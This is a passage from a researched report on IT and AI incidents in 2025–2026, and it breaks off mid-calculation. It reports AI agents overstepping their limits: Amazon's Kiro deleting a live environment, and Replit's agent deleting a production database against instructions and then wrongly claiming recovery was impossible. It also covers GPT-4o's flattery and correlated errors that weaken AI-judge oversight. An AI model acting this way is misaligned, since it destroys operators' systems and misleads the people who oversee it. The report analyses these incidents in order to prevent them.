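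Other disputes are about who pays for the losses that airlines and travellers suffered. Caulder (2026) reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that Delta's passengers can pursue some previously dismissed claims against the airline. United Airlines is suing the insurer Homesite for $5 million. The airline says its seven other insurers paid their shares, according to Insurance Business's *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

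### Whether the market rewards brittle systems

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan blamed the outage on market incentives in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, published on the blog Schneier on Security. They argued that companies profit from running with few staff and no spare systems as long as nothing breaks. Gradual releases take engineers' time, and backups cost money that customers would also rather save. When a supplier makes a serious mistake, most of the harm falls on other people, so its managers have too little reason to prevent it.

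CrowdStrike's accounts support part of this argument. By the end of January 2026, it had recorded about $178 million in expenses related to the outage, after expected insurance payments. That is about 3% of Parametrix's estimate of what the Fortune 500 lost. This figure mainly covers legal, professional and similar costs. It excludes revenue that CrowdStrike gave up through special deals for customers and anything it may still have to pay Delta.

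Investors imposed a much larger penalty at first. CrowdStrike's share price fell by 32% within days, wiping out $25 billion of its value. A lasting loss of that size would give any management a strong reason to test more carefully. But Schneier and Raghavan predicted that such falls would be temporary, and CrowdStrike has since prospered. Its revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026 was 28% higher than a year earlier, according to TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*. It also agreed to buy another security company, Zscaler, for about $43.9 billion in shares.

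Customers may have stayed because Falcon stops attacks, or because CrowdStrike improved its releases after the outage, so the company's recovery does not prove that carelessness is profitable. The shareholders who sued could not prove that executives had put speed above everything else.

One reader objected that other companies, such as Cloudflare, face the same market but use better methods. Cloudflare is a poor example, because its own settings still skipped the gradual release process when they caused outages in late 2025. The reader's stronger point was that airlines and hospitals often buy security software to satisfy compliance rules, which may make them less likely to leave a supplier after a failure. If so, regulation is part of the problem, and more of it will help only if it changes how companies prepare for failure.

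Schneier and Raghavan wanted regulators to require a process rather than a fixed list of tests, because software changes too quickly for a list to stay useful. Their model was Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey tool deliberately causes failures so that engineers learn to build systems that survive them. A rule based on this approach might require a security company to send test machines a deliberately broken file and show that the machines recover. This would have been a good test of Falcon, because CrowdStrike had designed its pattern reader to cope with bad files.

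The outage also shows the danger of relying on one supplier. More than half of the Fortune 500 use CrowdStrike, so a fault on less than 1% of Windows machines disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500. Software companies did better, partly because many of their servers run Linux. Of the more than 6,000 technology businesses that Parametrix monitors, 700 reported an interruption that day, compared with about 300 on a normal day. Some earlier outages at other suppliers had affected more than 1,000.

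Dividing the machines among ten equally reliable suppliers would not lower the average number of crashes, but each outage would be about a tenth of the size. CrowdStrike's planned purchase of Zscaler, which regulators and shareholders still have to approve, would instead bring more customers under one supplier. About 8,000 of Zscaler's customers do not yet use CrowdStrike's products, and CrowdStrike hopes to sell to them. The purchase alone would not allow one bad file to crash the computers of both companies' customers, but combining the two update systems or persuading Zscaler's customers to install Falcon could.

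## Two updates to AI models in 2025: ChatGPT's flattery and Cloudflare's bot detector

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, praise bad ideas and encourage users who were angry or about to do something rash. The chatbot still ran and answered as quickly as before, so the fault was less obvious than the one in CrowdStrike's file, which crashed the computers that received it. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare had a more familiar kind of failure, when a file for its machine-learning bot detector grew too large and stopped most of the traffic on its network.

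### How thumbs-up buttons changed GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. These signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

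The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's replies. It also changed the chatbot's memory and included newer training data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless individually can together make a model flattering. Suppose a frank answer scores 10 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes takes 4 points off that lead. Any one change leaves the frank answer 6 points ahead, and any two leave it 2 points ahead. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2 points, and training starts to favour it. Only a test of the model with all three changes could reveal the problem, and only if it measured flattery.

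### Why the tests and the user trial missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's maths, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, its word for excessive flattery and agreement, but no release test measured it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

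OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new model's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back the next day.

An A/B test works like the first stage of a staged rollout, but the calculation in the CrowdStrike case assumed that a faulty update would make a test machine fail visibly. Here the fault improved the figures OpenAI was watching, so a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. If each user in a trial prefers the flattering version with a probability of 55%, a majority of 100 users will prefer it about 82% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 users will prefer it practically every time.

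OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off, even though the measurements had not detected a problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Managers released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

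### A weekend of complaints

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored the update for two days and decided by Sunday to withdraw it. That night, engineers tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This change was itself a fast configuration update, and in this case the speed helped. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

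OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not say how many used the faulty version, but 2% of them would be 10 million people, more than the 8.5 million computers that CrowdStrike crashed. A flattering reply usually does far less harm than a crashed hospital computer.

The rollback removed only some of the flattery. It restored the March version, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The default model became less flattering in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

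OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the user trial went well. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned to offer some updates to volunteers first, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes were sensible, but the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 a memo to staff set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return visits were one of the measures that had favoured the flattering version in April.

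### A sign error in 2019

OpenAI had accidentally trained a model towards the wrong goal before, through a much cruder error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment in which researchers used people's ratings to train a model to write text they preferred. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people would rate worst.

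Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language, so the model still wrote fluent English while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. The raters were told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it was given to continue.

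The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. With one, a rater could have stopped the training that night. OpenAI's testers in 2025 had no such power, though their doubts were also less clear-cut. Anyone who read the 2019 model's output would have known it was bad, whereas the flattering GPT-4o was pleasant enough to come out ahead in a trial.

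### What harm the flattery did

Experiments give the clearest evidence that chatbot flattery can affect people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants read about a dispute in which human readers had judged the person asking for advice to be wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the human readers. In the other study, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Flattery made people less willing to repair the conflict. The studies measured intentions rather than later behaviour, and they did not test the April update.

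The evidence on serious harm is harder to interpret. The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, the journalists could not tell how many of these crises would have happened anyway. Some of the conversations also began before the April update. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April, had started discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March.

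OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. This figure shows how many vulnerable people a change in the model's tone can reach, but it does not measure harm from flattery. Any group that large will include some people with these conditions, and the sample dates from after GPT-5's release.

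Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco court agreed to handle twelve cases together (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Of the eight cases described in the request for that order, five include wrongful-death claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By June 2026, one family's lawyers counted at least 18 related cases, and Florida's attorney general had also sued OpenAI (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*).

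OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide. He decided only whether it could continue alongside a similar state court case, not whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

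GPT-4o's flattery plausibly contributed to some of these crises, but nobody yet knows how many. The update lasted about four days, and its effects may be impossible to separate from those of the versions before and after it.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's bot detector scores every request to a customer's website by how likely it is to have come from a program. A machine-learning model calculates the score from traits of the request, called "features", which are listed in a file. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and in November 2025 Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once so that the detector could keep up with new kinds of bot.

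Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, made at 11:05 UTC to improve security. The query that produced the file asked for a table's columns but did not specify which database to look in. Until then it had returned columns from only one database. The new permissions gave it access to a second, which held the same columns, so the file now contained duplicates. The model used about 60 features, and the software that read the file had set aside memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200. The program was written on the assumption that this error could never happen, so it stopped, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

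Cloudflare's numbers are not quite consistent. Cloudflare wrote in its post that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. The file must either have more than tripled in size or have already listed many features that the model did not use.

An automated test detected the failure at 11:31, about ten minutes after it began, but finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were changing the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already changed. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated. The pattern looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on outside computers, happened to go down too.

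By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after they sent out an older one. So many people then tried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel that it slowed down again for almost an hour. Everything was working normally by 17:06.

The engineers had introduced the change to database permissions gradually, as good practice recommends. But the file it affected went to every server within minutes, so the gradual rollout could not limit the damage. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the file alternated between good and bad versions.

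Cloudflare was replacing its traffic-handling software, and some customers were still using the old version. Only the new version stopped when it read the oversized file. Like GPT-4o, the old version kept running but produced wrong output. It gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as bots. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people.

Cloudflare's later repairs protect better against another crash than against wrong answers from the bot detector. A server that cannot read a new file now falls back on the old one or, if there is no old file, lets traffic through without a bot score. This does not help when the server can read the new file but the file makes the detector worse. In that case, gradual release limits the damage only if monitoring can detect the bad results. In April 2026, Cloudflare also had more than 200 employees practise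 using emergency tools, because its ordinary tools depend on the network that employees may have to repair.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

One way to look for wrong answers that cause no crash is to have a second AI model check the first model's output. Companies already use models as "judges" to score the output of new versions, because models are much faster and cheaper than people. A judge helps only if it detects mistakes that the first model missed.

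Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this fails. They took models' answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

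Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, another 2025 study, compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and also found that the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement between models, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also choose those more often than chance predicts. But it makes little difference to someone who wants a second opinion whether two models agree on a wrong answer because they had similar training or because the question is misleading.

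Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone wrongly rejected by one model would have had little chance of an independent assessment from the others.

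Studies from 2026 found the same problem in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. The majority vote was hardly better than the best single model.

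The usual way to express this is to ask how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the answer is

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The same bracket multiplied the variance in the 1,000-agent example. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

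Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used the same measure in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* on judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Their open-weight models, which anyone can download, were smaller and less accurate than the leading commercial models.

| Panel of judges | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
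| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Shared errors can also mislead a company that is deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every judge's vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better when a proper test showed no significant difference.

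Models make the same mistakes in other fields too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

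Mistakes in the answer keys may inflate these figures. If a key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same error, and this matters most for models that are right more than 90% of the time. People also often disagree on the answers to Kohli's questions. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain all the high correlations, because they have appeared in so many kinds of task, but the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. None of these studies measured whether models miss the same dangerous faults in software updates.

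### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

Suppose one AI model approves updates and makes the wrong decision 8% of the time. A company adds a second model with the same error rate and acts only when both agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of cases, or 0.64%. If their errors have correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

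With p = 0.08 and the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among the three leading models, this gives 0.0064 + 0.0412 = 0.0476. The second model reduces errors from 8% to about 4.8%, which is useful but still more than seven times the rate the company would expect from two independent checks.

A weaker model can sometimes be a better second check than a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight ones. The open-weight models were wrong 34% of the time, but if one of them checked a leading model, both would be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, fewer than with a second leading model. But the weaker model would wrongly object to about 30% of all decisions, compared with about 3% for the stronger one. Someone would have to review those objections, and the testers in Anthropic's study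 became less careful as requests piled up.

A second model judging GPT-4o's answers might easily miss their flattery. In the disputes in the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o sided with people whom human readers had judged to be wrong. Another model trained on similar human approval could have the same tendency and give the flattering answer a high score. A test written to detect flattery has a better chance of catching it, because it does not depend on the judging model's general standard for a good answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against a small set of examples that people have labelled carefully, which would reveal some of the mistakes the judges share.

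Cloudflare now uses AI for a narrower job, comparing all new code with a list of written rules. A person then reviews anything that seems to break one. Cloudflare believes such rules would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that let an oversized file cause a crash in November, but engineers wrote it after that outage, when they knew what to look for. The rule also takes little judgement to apply, so an ordinary program without a language model's blind spots could also search for the shortcut.

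## Amazon, 2025 and 2026: AI agents that change live systems

On the night of 19 October 2025, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, deleted the internet addresses of a database that much of AWS relies on. The resulting outage lasted more than 14 hours. It took ChatGPT offline, and the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The program followed fixed rules, and no AI agent was involved. Two months later, an AI agent reportedly chose to delete part of a live AWS system, which interrupted one minor service for 13 hours.

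### A race between two programs

Computers find one another through the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like an address book. A program that needs Amazon's DynamoDB database looks up its name and receives a list of numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two kinds of program keep that list up to date. A Planner monitors the servers and regularly writes a new plan for sharing traffic among them. Three Enactors in separate locations apply the plans, so the others can carry on if one breaks.

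The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which two processes happen to finish.

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then began to apply the plan but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
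4. The second Enactor was clearing away old plans and deleted the one that the first had just applied. All the addresses for that entry disappeared at once.

The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more reliable, but this race could not have happened with only one. The failure fits Perrow's claim that added safeguards can create new accidents.

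### Why a three-hour fault lasted 14 hours

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and customers could reach the database again by 2:40 a.m. The disruption did not fully end until 2:20 p.m., so about four-fifths of it came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

The database outage then caused other failures. AWS rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. A management program holds a temporary "lease" on each machine and has to check in every few minutes to keep it. The program needed the database to do this, so leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the program had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another job to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, but engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the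 machines that ran the program.

By then, network settings for new servers were also arriving late. An automatic health check tested some of these servers before their settings arrived, wrongly marked them as broken and took them out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the part of the system that was removing the most capacity.

At its peak, the outage affected more than 75 AWS services, according to Converge Digest. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, and most of the disruption was in the Northern Virginia region. But Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, relied on that region to look up some users worldwide, so those users could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half.

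AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but it still locked customers out because a program that supplied account details was returning invalid data. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that program only if it failed to respond. Cloudflare's bot detector had a similar weakness.

AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, could remove when health checks failed.

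### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, can change live systems as well as write code. In mid-December 2025, engineers let it change the system behind Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending. Four people familiar with the incident told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees also said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that nobody had required the usual second approval.

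Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its published reply, Amazon said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. The company has since started requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

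The newspaper also reported an earlier incident, which three employees linked to an older AI assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. AWS commits to publishing a report only after failures that have a broad and significant effect on customers, and this failure was too small to qualify. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to protect the product's reputation.

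### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly fit together. The employees said Kiro chose to delete the environment, and Amazon said the engineer's excessive permissions allowed it. Amazon's published reply did not deny that Kiro made the choice. The harm required both a bad decision to delete the environment and permission to carry it out.

The main disagreement is over Amazon's statement that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". That would be fair if an engineer given the same job would have been just as likely to delete the environment. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake but pointed out that an AI agent made this one. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To show that they are equally common, it would have to publish how many jobs agents and people each did and how many of each group's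 jobs went wrong.

Even if agents made destructive mistakes no more often per job than engineers, they would cause ten times as many outages if they did ten times as many jobs. The phrase "user error" also leaves out Amazon's design choice to let its agents inherit the permissions of whoever ran them.

### The briefing note of March 2026

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four severe incidents in a week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the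 engineering meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The AI contributed to the error, but a person made the change, so this was not an automated decision in the sense used here.

Amazon's denial was narrower than the note. It covered incidents from a single week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg. A change could also be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code, if an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. But the note does not prove that AI caused the trend. Some engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which Amazon also disputed.

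Reports of a new sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. In the version of the Financial Times story that SoylentNews (2026) reproduced, junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Another version leaves out "will now", so it could also describe an existing rule. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. If the two-review rule applied whether or not engineers had used AI, Amazon's denial could be literally true even though reviews had become stricter.

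By autumn, Amazon's public guidance was about how to judge engineers' work. The company had earlier aimed for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, news emerged in May 2026 that some employees were giving AI tools unnecessary work to raise their usage scores. One of these tools was an agent that could release code.

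A memo of 27 October, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), called usage counts "deeply flawed" and told staff to measure long-term results instead. It still said AI would be at the centre of software engineering. Dropping the incentive to use agents needlessly should reduce risk a little, but it does not limit what an agent can do once someone runs it.

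### The Replit database

An earlier incident at another company had a similar cause. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it recovered the data.

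Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised. He promised to separate development databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Separate databases would have made the deletion impossible, whereas Lemkin had only asked the agent to leave the system alone. His experience is also a reason to test a backup before trusting an agent's account of what can be recovered.

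### Whether AI-written changes fail more often

Two incidents are too few to tell whether agents make more mistakes than people. Several studies from 2026 compared large numbers of code changes. By most of their measures, AI-written code did at least as well as human-written code once in use.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found that 3.45% of 23,333 patches by AI agents and 7.40% of 36,991 by people contained changes that could break other software relying on the same code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that developers later reversed 1.1% of changes made by Anthropic's Claude Code, a rate 32% lower than for human changes.

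*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) tracked code from review into use. AI-written changes failed to build (the step that turns source code into a working program) about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but developers reversed them about 0.9 times as often. This suggests that tests and reviewers caught many of the extra mistakes before release, so the lower reversal rate does not justify removing those checks.

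Projects also reject many of the changes that agents propose. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 proposed changes and found that projects accepted 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 43% of those from Copilot. Studies of accepted code therefore leave out much of the agents' worst work.

Another measure in the census also favours AI. When a person fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous change to that file only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. But the measure counts only fixes by people, and developers may ask the agent to repair its own mistakes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab that gives some support to this suspicion. They found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections.

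Companies that sell software tools tend to publish gloomier figures. Agarwal and colleagues list a press release from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, claiming that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. Issues found in review may never cause a failure, and CodeRabbit profits if customers worry about them. A survey by CloudBees, another software supplier, may be more useful because it covered companies' own rules. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), 93% of organisations said they had a formal review process for AI-generated code, but only 56% said they always enforced it.

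A lower failure rate can still mean more failures if the number of changes rises. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulated software teams and found that AI-written code raised one team's releases by 44%, from 3.6 to 5.2 a week. If each release were 0.9 times as likely to fail, total failures would change by a factor of

1.44 × 0.9 ≈ 1.30,

an increase of 30%. The simulation itself was more pessimistic. In its more capable team, failed releases doubled from 0.31 to 0.63 a week, though such results depend on what the researchers assumed about AI's mistakes.

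None of these studies measures how often agents cause serious outages. Reversing a misspelt label counts the same as reversing a change that stopped a shop from taking orders. The studies also examine code that agents submit to a project, while in the Replit and Kiro incidents agents acted directly on live systems. An agent that writes better code than most engineers could still be dangerous if it is able to delete a database.

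### Limiting what an agent can do

The first defence is to give each agent its own permissions, limited to what its job requires. An agent that investigates a fault might be able to read logs and propose a repair but not delete anything. This adds almost no delay to permitted work, but the agent has to wait for a person when it needs something outside its permissions, and someone must keep the permissions up to date. Engineers under pressure may grant broad access to avoid those interruptions. Amazon attributed the Kiro incident to a misconfigured role, so permissions should not be the only barrier.

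A second approver can catch a dangerous action that the permissions allow. If a company's agents made 500 changes a day and each review took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours of work a day. If only 2% could delete data or disrupt a live service, reviewing just those would take 100 minutes. Fewer requests should also keep reviewers more attentive, as Anthropic's experiment suggested. Each risky change would still have to wait for a suitable reviewer, which could take minutes during the day or hours overnight.

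Backups limit the harm when both of these fail, provided the agent cannot delete them too. The company can keep copies under a separate account and lock them for a fixed period, so that even an administrator cannot erase them early. Making copies takes storage but hardly slows everyday work. Recovery takes time because engineers have to restore the data and check it. Anything written since the last copy is lost, which is half an hour of data on average if backups are hourly. Backups also don't keep a service running while engineers rebuild it.

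The last defence is a limit on how much one change can affect. Suppose an agent may change only 5% of a company's servers at a time and must wait ten minutes between batches. The full change needs 20 batches and 19 pauses, so it takes at least 190 minutes, but a fault that appears within ten minutes reaches only 5% of the servers. The limit has to apply to all agents together, because ten agents that each changed a different 5% could affect half the servers at once. It also has to be enforced outside the agents, by a system they cannot change.

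Such limits can do harm in an emergency. AWS's planned cap on removing capacity would have helped in October 2025, when the health checks were wrong. But if the servers really were broken, the cap would keep some customers going to them for longer. A complete ban on changes is even more disruptive. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to stop all code changes during its busiest seasons. This lowered the risk of outages, but developers lost too much working time, so the company moved to a system that adjusts its restrictions to the risk.

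## The outages of November 2026: Microsoft, air traffic control, banks and the rush to patch

During 2026, AI models found security flaws far faster than people had before. Organisations hurried to patch them, because a security fix, unlike a new feature, can't safely wait until a company's busiest season ends. Between 12 and 17 November, serious failures hit Microsoft 365, the US air traffic control network, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government communications. Some politicians and technology executives blamed hasty patching for much of the trouble. There is good evidence that a patch caused the NSA's outage, weaker evidence for JPMorgan's, and almost none for the other two.

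### A fault that waited three months

Gateway servers route users' requests to Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other online office services. On 12 November many of them stopped responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the explanation that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, published a few days later.

The trouble began with a fix that Microsoft started to release for the gateway servers in July. The fix contained a latent defect that could cause "lock contention", in which tasks queue for a shared resource that only one can use at a time. If the queue grows too long, the server has no capacity left to respond to requests.

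Microsoft released the fix gradually over several weeks, after which it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had missed the defect because Microsoft's laboratories mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The contention was worse on newer machines, where more cores let more tasks compete at once. The gradual release could not reveal the defect because the conditions that triggered it had not yet occurred, as was also the case with CrowdStrike's mismatched template.

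At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, according to El Cronista (2026), an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Such moves are routine. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline, which Lamanna attributed to an unrelated issue the day before. Microsoft had enough spare servers to cope with that loss alone, but about 15 hours after the Teams move, American traffic reached its daily peak and the servers began to lock up.

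An example with invented loads shows how two tolerable problems can add up to an intolerable one. Suppose 100 servers each run at 70% of their capacity. If 14 go offline, the other 86 share the work, and each runs at

70% / 0.86 ≈ 81%.

If traffic then grows by 20%, the load on each server rises to

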